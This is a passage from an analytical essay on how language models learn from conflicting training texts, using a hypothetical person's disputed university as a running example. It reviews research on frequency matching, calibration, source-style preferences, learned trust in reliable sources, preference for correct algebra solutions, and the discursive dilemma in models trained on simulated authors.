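Models can recognise answers that they don't produce, so yes-or-no questions are a useful check. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings, and tracked whether each model could produce the answer and whether it could judge a proposed answer correctly. The models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

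Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training texts to give each fact a new answer. The models soon produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. Asking such a model an open question in many wordings would not reveal the conflict.

The tester would ask separately whether Cavalli studied at Arden, at Belmar and at a third university, Dunmore. A model that had learned both claims should accept Arden and Belmar but reject Dunmore, while one that accepts all three may just tend to say yes. A model might also accept Belmar because the texts link Cavalli to it in another way, perhaps as a place where he later taught. Dunmore should therefore be a university with a similar link to him.

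Even strong models make enough mistakes on such questions that they may accept two conflicting answers when their sources agree. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013, it produced the correct final score half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. If the two judgements are independent, it would accept both scores in about 10% of cases (0.80 × 0.12), although published records of a game presumably agree on the score. Accepting both answers is evidence of conflicting sources only if it is clearly more common than on similar facts that nobody disputes.

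### Words that pull the answer

Irrelevant words in a prompt can also affect an answer. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) calls this effect semantic leakage and finds it in 13 models. In the title's example, a prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, and the model answers that he is a school bus driver. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the effect persists even when the detail concerns someone else and so gives no reasonable clue to the answer, as when a prompt mentions that Henry likes koalas and then asks for Michael's favourite food.

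If one wording calls Cavalli "a keen sailor" and Belmar is by the sea, the model might answer Belmar because of that phrase alone. The tester can remove the phrase and see whether the answer changes back, or add it to questions about people with no connection to Belmar. If the model starts answering Belmar for them too, the phrase is causing the answer.

A common association can also displace a rarer one when the training texts don't contradict each other. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* tested OLMo-7B with requests for famous people who met two conditions, such as being Black and being an AI scientist. The model consistently met one condition and ignored the other. Counts in its training data, Dolma, showed that the texts often mentioned a more common alternative to the ignored condition.

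The table gathers these checks.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that favours contradictory sources |
|---|---|---|
| The model is guessing | Ask about similar invented people; search the training texts | The answers are specific to Cavalli, and the texts support both universities |
| Random drawing or rounding | Repeat each wording, with random drawing on and off | Belmar keeps a large probability under one wording, or answers differ more between wordings than between repeats |
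| The rewording changed the question | Spell out what is being asked, then reword only that version | Both answers still appear |
| Only some wordings reach the fact | Supply the start of each answer; ask yes-or-no questions about both answers and a third | The model recognises both answers and rejects the third |
| An associated word pulls the answer | Remove the word; add it to questions about other people | Both answers appear without the word |

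Several causes may operate at once, and most of these results mean little without a comparison. A convincing study would compare two sets of facts that differ only in whether their sources disagree.

### DYNAMICQA

Marjanović and colleagues tried a comparison of this kind with real facts. Their dataset has 5,689 questions, each paired with two different answers. The 2,500 "static" questions concern facts whose Wikidata entries nobody had edited. The 2,495 "temporal" questions concern facts whose entries had 2 to 23 edits. The other 694 questions are "disputable" and come from controversial Wikipedia articles in which one editor changed a word and another changed it back. The researchers filtered out anonymous edits, which might be vandalism, and changes that preserved the meaning. Human annotators then checked the questions but agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where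 1 is perfect agreement).

They tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 with about 7 billion weights each. Each model answered first from memory and then with a passage that supported one of the two answers. For static and temporal facts, one passage came from Wikipedia and the other was a copy in which a similar name replaced the answer. A model counted as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer only after receiving the passage. It counted as stubborn if it repeated its earlier answer when the passage contradicted it.

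| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory, static | 13.1% | 9.0% | 12.4% |
| Correct from memory, temporal | 10.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Persuaded, static | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| Persuaded, temporal | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Persuaded, disputable | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Semantic entropy from memory, static | 17.71 | 11.49 | 10.43 |
| Semantic entropy from memory, temporal | 17.35 | 11.74 | 11.09 |
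| Semantic entropy from memory, disputable | 18.97 | 12.42 | 10.40 |

(The entropies come from a formula based on the probabilities of whole answers, so they aren't comparable with the figures in bits given earlier.)

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more intra-memory conflict about changeable facts, and that this conflict makes the models harder to correct with documents. The difference in how easily documents change the models' answers is large and appears in all three models, but the evidence that intra-memory conflict causes it is much weaker.

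If the models had learned competing answers to the changeable questions, entropy should be higher on those questions. It was higher in four of the six comparisons with static facts. Llama 2 had slightly lower entropy on temporal facts, and Qwen2 on disputable ones. Pham and colleagues cite the study as showing that models are more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones, but this holds for only two of the three models.

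Entropy and edit counts also behaved differently, although both should reflect conflict. For Llama 2 on temporal facts, Marjanović and colleagues measured how far each passage shifted the model's distribution of answers. This shift had a correlation of 0.003 with semantic entropy and −0.27 with the number of edits. The second correlation is clearly not due to chance, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The correlation with edits was also negative in the other two models, while the correlation with entropy changed sign between models. They acknowledge that entropy may also reflect other things, such as words that often occur together. Augenstein concludes that the field needs new measures of intra-memory conflict.

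Missing knowledge may explain much of the entropy. The models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly from memory, so they had probably never learned most of the facts. Some wrong answers to temporal questions may have been outdated values the models had learned, but accuracy was nearly as low on static facts, which had no recorded changes.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that the unpersuaded models were keeping to what they had learned. The share of persuaded cases was 17 to 19 percentage points lower for temporal facts than for static ones, but the share of stubborn cases was only 0.6 to 3.2 points higher. So in most of the additional failures, the model didn't repeat its original answer. The passages may have been harder to use. For example, an article about a footballer who has changed clubs is likely to name several clubs, and a model may pick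 the wrong one.

Edit counts are also an indirect measure of what the training texts contain. An editor may correct a typing error or add a second true value, and the old value may never have appeared anywhere else. Websites may also contradict one another about a fact whose Wikidata entry nobody has edited.

The experiment also did not test whether the models had learned both values of a temporal fact, because the altered passages used a similar name rather than the value Wikidata had previously recorded. A better test would use a model whose training texts are published and count the passages that support each recorded value. The tester could then check whether the model accepts both values but rejects the similar name.

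## How training on contradictory texts decides the answer

Marjanović and colleagues could not tell how many training texts supported each answer to their questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the contradictory texts themselves. Such experiments are easier to interpret if we first work out what training on the 100 mentions of Cavalli should produce.

### Why prediction leads to frequency matching

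Each word in the training texts adds −log₂ p to the prediction loss, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose the same words come before the university's name in all 100 mentions, and let p be the model's probability of Arden. The average loss per mention is

L(p) = −0.6 log₂ p − 0.4 log₂(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.971 bits, the entropy of a 60/40 split. The loss is 1 bit at p = 0.5. It rises to 2.67 bits at p = 0.99, because the loss on each mention of Belmar is then 6.6 bits.

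The result holds for any number of answers. The loss equals the entropy of the answers' shares in the texts plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those shares and the model's probabilities. The model can change only the divergence, which is zero when the probabilities equal the shares. Minimising prediction loss therefore leads to frequency matching, where the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share in the training texts, regardless of which university Cavalli actually attended.

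The loss depends on the probabilities a model assigns, so it penalises a model that is too confident in the majority claim. Frequency matching is still a poor way to guess the university in a randomly chosen mention. Always guessing Arden would be right 60% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the frequencies would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

The same calculation applies separately to each context, meaning the words before the answer. If 90% of the mentions in one context name Arden, the best probability for Arden there is 0.9, whatever the overall split. The result is Model A only if the texts are split 60/40 in every context. Real texts rarely repeat a long context exactly, so a model has to treat similar contexts alike. The derivation doesn't determine which contexts count as similar.

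There is good evidence that ordinary training brings probabilities close to this ideal on average. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question from many models, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was correct. Nearly all the base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. On questions where 70% of a model's answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is much like the derivation above. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, a simple adjustment would reduce its loss, and training has probably already made any adjustment that is easy to learn.

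Calibration is an average over many questions, so a model could be calibrated overall and still give Arden 80%. Calibration can also disappear in later training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned to imitate good answers, and one further trained to favour answers that judges preferred. Only the last was badly calibrated. Training on rewards has a different optimum from training on prediction. If a grader accepts Arden 60% of the time and Belmar 40% of the time, a model that answers Arden with probability p has an expected reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when it always answers Arden (p = 1). Most models in use have had some training of this kind, so their probabilities may no longer match the frequencies in the texts.

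### When the style of a text predicts its claim

Suppose half the mentions of Cavalli come from formal texts, such as obituaries and university histories, and half from casual ones, such as forum posts.

| Texts | Arden | Belmar | Best probability of Arden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 formal | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 50 casual | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A model that ignores style can't get its average loss below 0.971 bits. A model that gives Arden a probability of 90% in formal contexts and 30% in casual ones has a loss of 0.469 bits on the formal texts and 0.881 bits on the casual ones, or 0.675 bits on average. Tracking style lowers the average loss by 0.296 bits per mention, so training pushes the model towards tracking it.

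If the style of a question has the same effect as the style of a training text, the model answers Arden with a probability of 90% when a question about Cavalli is formal and 30% when it is casual. The total entropy is still 0.971 bits, with 0.675 within wordings and 0.296 between them, so this model lies between Model A and Model B. But if the software always picks the most likely word, every formal question gets Arden and every casual question gets Belmar, as with Model B. On this account, the answers change because the model is predicting what each kind of text would have contained, not because it is malfunctioning.

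The weak point is the assumption that a question's style affects the answer the way a text's style affects what follows in it. The model may have learned to keep the style of a request separate from the facts in the reply, so a casual question might not get the answer a forum post would give.

### Newspapers against novels

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two incompatible versions of each life, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. Each version appeared in five texts, with one version in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in a different style, such as a novel's. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on these texts, they compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of short sentences, one from each version. Their preference score for a style is the share of pairs in which the model gave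 that style's version the higher probability.

Each version had the same number of texts, so the score would be about 50% if only frequency mattered. Claims from newspapers beat claims from novels in 63.9% of pairs. Newspapers also beat social media (60.7%), and scientific reports beat novels (61.8%), while newspapers and scientific reports were about even. Correctly spelled texts beat misspelled ones in 59.5% of pairs. Newspapers also had an advantage over social media in Pythia 6.9B (77.3%) and in two Chinese models trained on Chinese texts (57.2% and 60.1%). Within the Pythia family, this advantage grew with model size. These scores count how often one version was more probable, not by how much, so the difference in each pair could be tiny even when the score is 64%.

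Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison with test sentences in the style of a novel. The newspaper's version won in 64.8% of pairs, even though every novel-style training text supported the novel's version. If the model had matched frequencies within each style, the novel's version should have won almost every time.

| Fact | Newspaper version more probable, plain sentences | Newspaper version more probable, novel-style sentences |
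|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 80.1% | 57.0% |
| Birthplace | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| University | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| Degree subject | 63.7% | 83.5% |
| Employer | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 63.9% | 64.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the style of the test sentence has no significant effect. That is true of the average, but the wording clearly affected some answers. The score for birth dates fell by 23 points and the score for degree subjects rose by 20, so the wording didn't consistently push answers towards the texts with the matching style.

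This counts against the simplest formal/casual explanation, in which a model gives the casual texts' answer because the question sounds casual. It doesn't rule out narrower cues. If obituaries favour Arden and are also the most likely texts to contain the phrase "alma mater", a question with that phrase might lead the model to answer Arden even though the question's general style makes no difference. The test sentences were also short, while each training text gave all five facts in one passage, so the model may not have treated them as the same kind of text. A direct test would train a model on texts with the 45/5 and 15/35 splits and ask about each person in both styles.

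### Agreement with other texts

The fine-tuning texts gave both styles equal support, so they don't explain the newspaper advantage. Li and colleagues propose that it comes from the initial training, in which newspapers and scientific reports tend to agree with other texts, while novels often contradict them. A model that has learned this pattern can use a text's style to predict whether its claims will appear elsewhere, and may learn more from texts in styles where this is likely.

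To test this, they trained a model to favour some invented sources over others. Each made-up biography began with "According to" and the name of a fictional newspaper from one of two groups, A or B. For some people, the training data also included biographies with no source, which supported A's version more often than B's. For the rest, it included only one text from each group. The researchers then tested which version the model favoured for this second set of people. When the unsourced biographies had supported both groups equally, the model favoured A's version close to 50% of the time. This share rose as their support for A increased, and at nine to one it kept rising for about ten passes through the data. The model had therefore applied what it learned about the sources to people for whom the training data had no other texts.

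The model can also learn this preference when the sources share a name. In another version, every biography cited the same publication, Global News, but group A had volume numbers below 1,000 and group B had numbers above it. The model learned to favour the volumes that agreed with other texts, although it had to compare numbers to tell the groups apart.

Li and colleagues also changed the original preference for newspapers over novels. When extra texts supported both styles equally, the preference disappeared, and when they supported the novels nine to one, it reversed. This is strong evidence that agreement with other texts can create and remove such preferences during fine-tuning. It is less certain that agreement created them in the initial training, because Li and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment at that stage. Even without any conflict, the model learned facts faster from newspapers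 and scientific reports, so formal texts may be easier to learn from regardless of how often other texts agree with them.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why training on prediction alone could lead a model to track reliability. They trained small models on sequences containing two facts, which were either both correct or both replaced at random, so the first fact indicates whether the second is likely to be correct. When there are many possible answers and correct and random sequences are equally common, using this information reduces the prediction loss by up to 1 bit. After a false first fact, their models became less confident of the usual answer to the second. But a "correct" fact in this experiment is just the one that appears most often with its subject, so a model that tracks truth in this sense is tracking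 which answer is most common.

It is less clear that falsehoods cluster in ordinary texts. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels mark events that the article presents as not having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings could have two such labels and no falsehoods.

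Source labels can also affect how much a model learns from a text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a study of how much knowledge models can store, seven-eighths of the training text consisted of facts that the model saw too rarely to learn. This cut its capacity for the useful facts in the remaining eighth by a factor of 20. When every useful text began with a special marker, comparable to "wikipedia.org", capacity fell only by a factor of two, even though the marker's meaning was never explained to the model. The useful and useless facts didn't contradict each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would favor a marked source when sources disagree.

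In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, further texts without a source supported one of the two descriptions. When these texts agreed with TechNews every time, the model gave the TechNews description for 98% of the other chatbots. This fell to 92% when they agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, and to 60% when they favoured neither outlet.

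*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that has learned which source is reliable then learns more from that source's new claims. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and those with the other contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, with no questions to show which were right. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the string that had marked the correct definitions earlier. The difference was small but statistically significant.

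"Trust" may overstate what the model is doing. When asked directly which person an alias referred to, the model did better if the definition had come with a completely new string than if it had come with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also found that, in the standard setup, the model's internal state while answering a question did not reveal which string had accompanied the alias's definition. The model had probably learned more from one kind of definition during training, without being able to look up the source later.

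### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Frequency and source labels have no necessary connection with truth. Mathematics might be different because correct solutions follow rules that a model can learn, while mistakes may follow no pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x was simplified correctly to 2x + 15 in one text and incorrectly to 2x + 11 in another. Both solutions had the same format, so neither frequency nor style could favour the correct one.

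Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a wrong one overstates any preference for truth. Suppose that 50 texts say Cavalli went to Arden and another 50 name ten different universities, five times each. A model that matches these frequencies gives Arden 50% and each rival 5%. Arden is then ten times as likely as any rival, although the model gives it no more than its share of the texts. Random mistakes in algebra have the same effect. A model that can't predict which mistake will appear spreads its probability over all the likely ones, so the correct answer is much more likely than any one of them.

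Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have written, about 12 per problem on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + ΣP(wrong)],

where the sum covers all of them. A model that merely matches frequencies scores 50%, however many kinds of mistake there are. The table compares this share with the usual measure, which is how often the correct solution is more probable, per character, than the one wrong solution in the texts. The last column comes from models trained on errors that all followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

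| Weights in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct solution beats the one error, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. The usual measure gives 87.4%, or 37 points above chance, and so overstates the effect fourfold. The smaller models' apparent preference for mistakes is at least partly an artefact, because they put some probability on wrong solutions that never occurred in their training texts. In a related test, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1% even after training on texts without errors, while the largest gave it 99.7%.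 With a second set of texts, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the correct solution's share was above 50% for models with at least 12 million weights and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

The models showed no such preference when the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figure for the largest model was 49.3%. When a program made consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as "Japan" for every "France", the true paragraph was also more probable in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

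When the error is consistent, the model soon favors the false solution as its share of the texts grows. In the smallest model, the false solution was more probable in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the texts, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Errors that vary have much less effect. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, the 86-million-weight model still gave the correct one 36.1%, although it made up only 20% of the texts.

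Scattered errors do even less harm when the software always picks the most likely answer. If 40 texts named the right university and 60 were divided equally among six wrong ones, the right one would be chosen, with 40% against 10% for each of the others. This works without any preference for truth, as long as the mistakes differ from one another. If all 60 named the same wrong university, that one would be chosen every time.

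### Errors that a model can predict

Unlike errors from a consistent rule, random errors take many forms, and the model can't predict which one will appear. To isolate the effect of predictability, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 per problem, and changed how a program chose the one that appeared in the training text. In one version, it chose at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice, so a model could learn to predict it. Harder versions used the sum of two or three digits, or a calculation involving every number in the problem, which no model learned. The results below are for a model with 474 million weights, tested on new problems with solutions of equal length.

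| What determined the wrong answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% |
| Sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| Sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |
| No wrong answers in training | 97.2% |

Making the errors predictable removed the correct answer's advantage. This held in models with up to 3.08 billion weights, where the share was 56.6% with random errors and 43.7% with errors determined by a single digit.

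Compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability, so the models had not come to prefer the predictable error. Its share of the total fell below 50% because the other wrong answers also had some probability. The model may have moved towards the false system or just become less sure of the correct answer, and Krestnikov's saved results can't show which. The versions with random and predictable errors also used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the arithmetic.

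Krestnikov originally expected a false system to lose more probability the longer it takes to describe. Learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and a set of correct solutions compresses well because a few rules generate all of them. An earlier version of the paper supported this explanation with models trained on several competing false rules. Adding a second false rule raised the correct solution's win rate in comparisons from 47% to 79%. But its share of the total probability hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%), so the jump came entirely from the way the second rule divided the errors. Another experiment made a single false rule more complicated by increasing its number of constants from 1 to 64. The correct share should have risen, but in the 86-million-weight model it fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%.

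Krestnikov withdrew the claims that preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that consistent errors fall below chance, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The simplest rule in the second experiment is also hard to explain under the revised account. Consistency often protects an error, but this was a single consistent rule and the correct answer was still above 50% in every model, and at 62.6% in the smallest. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but nobody knows whether that explains the result.

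These models are tiny by current standards, and the method is hard to apply to ordinary facts. When Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with one altered name, each had about 2,800 possible wrong versions. A model trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct version only 5.6% of the total, so the measure was useless there. The network's design may also matter. A model with 413 million weights and an older design scored 51.2% against random errors, while one of almost the same size with a newer design scored 56.8%.

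Cavalli's case also differs from mathematics because no rule implies that Cavalli went to Arden, whereas a model can work out that 2x + 15 is correct. The 40 mentions of Belmar agree with one another, so they don't compete as random errors do. Unless other facts about Cavalli make one university more predictable, the number of texts naming each university and the signs of where those texts came from should matter more than anything Krestnikov measured.

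### Whether any of this is weighing evidence

Someone weighing the evidence about Cavalli would consider how many independent witnesses there are and how reliable each one is, but frequency matching only counts mentions. Every copy of a careless obituary counts in full, because giving Arden more probability lowers the loss on each copy. Training's tendency to favor truth over random errors is closer to good reasoning, since witnesses who are right agree with one another and those who make unrelated mistakes usually don't. But copies of an obituary also agree, and Krestnikov's results give no reason to expect that training would discount them.

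Learning to favour sources with a good record is the best candidate for responding to evidence. If a person trusts a newspaper because its past reports were accurate, we would still say that she had responded to evidence even if she forgot where she read a particular fact. The models of Li and colleagues and of Krasheninnikov and colleagues did something similar, but they learned which sources agreed with the other training texts. This agreement is a good guide to reliability only if those texts are mostly right and reasonably independent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that when the label on a definition was right 95% of the time, their model absorbed false definitions with the good label more than true ones with the bad label.

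Experiments with conflicting claims in the prompt suggest that models use information about reliability badly even when the prompt contains it. These experiments test how models use context rather than memory, so they are only indirect evidence about training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, even though repetition by the same source adds almost no evidence.

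*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an even simpler test, using multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt named the option a predictor had chosen and stated how often the predictor was right. At 25%, its choice carries no information, and at 0%, its choice is always wrong. Both models tested still moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in each case. They responded to the recommendation but largely failed to account for the predictor's accuracy.

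I would therefore call the learned preference for reliable sources a rudimentary form of weighing evidence, but not the effects of frequency and predictability.

In Cavalli's case, that preference would not favor the accounts of people who knew him unless those accounts resembled texts that other texts usually confirm.

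## How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

The authors who name Arden disagree with those who name Belmar about a single fact. A model's answers to several related questions can also contradict each other, even if no author in its training data was inconsistent. Social choice theory, which studies how individual opinions combine into collective ones, explains how this happens.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

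Three authors each rank three tennis players, a, b and c, by height. Each author is consistent, so one who thinks that a is taller than b and b is taller than c also thinks that a is taller than c.

| | a taller than b | b taller than c | c taller than a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 (a, b, c) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Author 2 (b, c, a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Author 3 (c, a, b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

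Each claim wins by two votes to one, but the three claims can't all be true. This is called the discursive dilemma. A majority vote on each sentence can produce an inconsistent set of judgements even when every voter is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the idea to a puzzle about courts, in which most judges may find that a contract forbade an act and most may find that the defendant did it, but most also find that he isn't liable.

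The dilemma can't arise with only two claims. If k claims can't all be true, every consistent author rejects at least one of them, so the shares of authors who accept each claim add up to at most k − 1. For two claims the sum is at most 1, so they can't both have a majority. For three it can reach 2, so two-thirds of the authors can accept each claim. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority voting can produce a contradiction if and only if the claims include a set of three or more that is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent when any one is dropped.

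The dilemma doesn't explain why a model answers both Arden and Belmar. Cavalli attended only one university, so no consistent author accepts both, and the two can't both have majority support. The dilemma can arise with a third candidate. If 40 authors named Arden, 30 Belmar and 30 Dunmore, each university would have a majority against it, although all 100 authors agree that he attended one of the three.

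The dilemma can also arise when the question about Cavalli's university is linked to other facts. Suppose the 100 authors also have views on what he studied and what Arden taught.

| Number of authors | Cavalli studied at Arden | He studied medicine | Arden never taught medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 | No (Belmar) | Yes | Yes |
| Total in favour | 60 | 70 | 70 |

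Every author's story makes sense, but the majority has Cavalli studying medicine at a university that never taught it.

Other ways of combining opinions can also produce inconsistent results from consistent opinions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example with three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's GDP figure is the product of the other two figures, but this doesn't hold for the medians or the averages of their estimates. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which implies a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion.

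List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule can always avoid this problem if it accepts any combination of consistent voters, counts all voters equally, and settles every claim in the same way from the votes on that claim alone. One way to avoid the problem is to drop the last condition and let the verdict on one claim depend on the verdicts on others.

### From frequencies to votes

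A model can match frequencies without taking a vote. If it matched the three authors, it would give each claim in the first table a probability of two-thirds. These probabilities are coherent, because you would get the same ones by picking one of the three authors at random and asking only her.

The contradiction appears when software turns the probabilities into separate answers. If the software always picks the most likely answer, all three answers are affirmative every time. If it draws each answer independently, all three are affirmative with probability 8/27 and negative with probability 1/27. The three claims cannot be all true or all false, so the answers contradict each other a third of the time.

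Always picking the most likely answer can also be an advantage, since it filters out scattered errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model that exactly matches the average of several experts can't beat the best of them if it draws its answers at random from that average. It may do so if the software strongly favours the most likely answer, which is in effect a majority vote among the experts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000 or 1,300. When moves were chosen with almost no randomness, both models played at a rating of about 1,500. But such a vote doesn't ensure that answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

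A model's answer also depends on the text that precedes it. Only Author 1 could have written that a is taller than b and b is taller than c, so a model that has learned the authors' habits should continue such a text with "a is taller than c". The same model gives the opposite answer when asked only about a and c. This kind of inconsistency should therefore be more common between separate conversations than within one answer.

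### An experiment with simulated authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, looked for this effect in models trained on text by simulated authors whose beliefs they knew exactly. The text was in an artificial language with names for 200 players and two relations that can be read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the players and wrote only sentences she believed, often arranged as short arguments.

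Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, who shared between none and three-quarters of the ranking as common knowledge. In half the societies, authors could state any comparison they believed, while in the other half they could compare only players fewer than 50 places apart in their ranking. Each society produced 101,000 texts, which were used to train a separate transformer from scratch.

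They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by hiding the relation and recording the probability the model gave to each of the two possibilities. They compared this with the sentence's vote ratio, the share of authors who would assert it. An author with no view, or none she could state, counted as half a vote. The table gives the mean squared difference between confidence and vote ratio.

| Society | No author can state a view | Up to a third can | One to two-thirds can | More than two-thirds can |
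|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 authors, all comparisons | 0.179 | 0.106 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| 15 authors, all comparisons | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 25 authors, all comparisons | – | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| 5 authors, near comparisons only | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.017 |
| 15 authors, near comparisons only | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| 25 authors, near comparisons only | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.010 |

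The models followed the votes fairly closely where most authors could state a view. The square roots of the figures in the last column give typical gaps of 10 to 15 percentage points.

The first column is more surprising, because it shows that the models were confident about comparisons no author had made. If no author can state a view, the vote ratio is 50% by definition, so a model would get a figure of 0.179 if it gave one answer a probability of 92% every time. The averages don't show whether the models combined one author's claim that a is taller than b with another's claim that b is taller than c, or were just guessing.

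To measure inconsistency, Betz and Richardson took sets of three sentences that can't all be true and counted a violation whenever the model's two lowest confidences added up to more than 1. Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints. Across societies, a model's violation rate correlated at 0.54 with the violation rate in its authors' vote ratios, so differences in the votes account for about 29% of the variation between models.

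Betz and Richardson conclude that sentence-by-sentence voting caused the inconsistency, since they see no alternative explanation. The correlation is decent evidence for this, but not conclusive. It compares only overall rates, so it doesn't show that the models were inconsistent on the same triples as the votes. Societies that disagree more may also be harder to learn from, and the models' confident guesses where no author had a view could add contradictions.

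The test is also stricter than the laws of probability. Confidences of two-thirds in each of the three claims about a, b and c count as a violation, although they are coherent. Confidences of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 also count as one, although a model with them would reject the first claim and so give consistent answers.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson then tried to repair the models with a procedure based on reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two fit together. At each step, the program prompted a model with sentences the model was confident of, let it continue the text, kept sentences from the 15% of texts it rated most probable, and trained it on them. Each run had 600 steps.

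In diverse societies of 15 authors who could make only near comparisons, the average violation rate fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement. The models' confidence usually dropped sharply at first but then grew again while violations continued to fall, so the models did not become consistent just by becoming unsure of everything.

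This can work because context affects what the model writes. After "a is taller than b" and "b is taller than c", the model writes "a is taller than c", even though it gives that sentence a low probability in isolation. Training on the sentence raises its probability even when that context is absent. Whether the model accepts one claim then depends on which others it accepts, unlike in a sentence-by-sentence vote. But when the three claims have equal support, the authors' views don't determine which one the model should give up, so the outcome presumably depends on which texts it happens to generate.

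In a 2023 follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson taught 15-author models a new fact that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own conclusions adjusted their related beliefs and stayed about as consistent as before. In models trained instead on the new fact together with their old beliefs, the measures of transitivity violation more than quadrupled.

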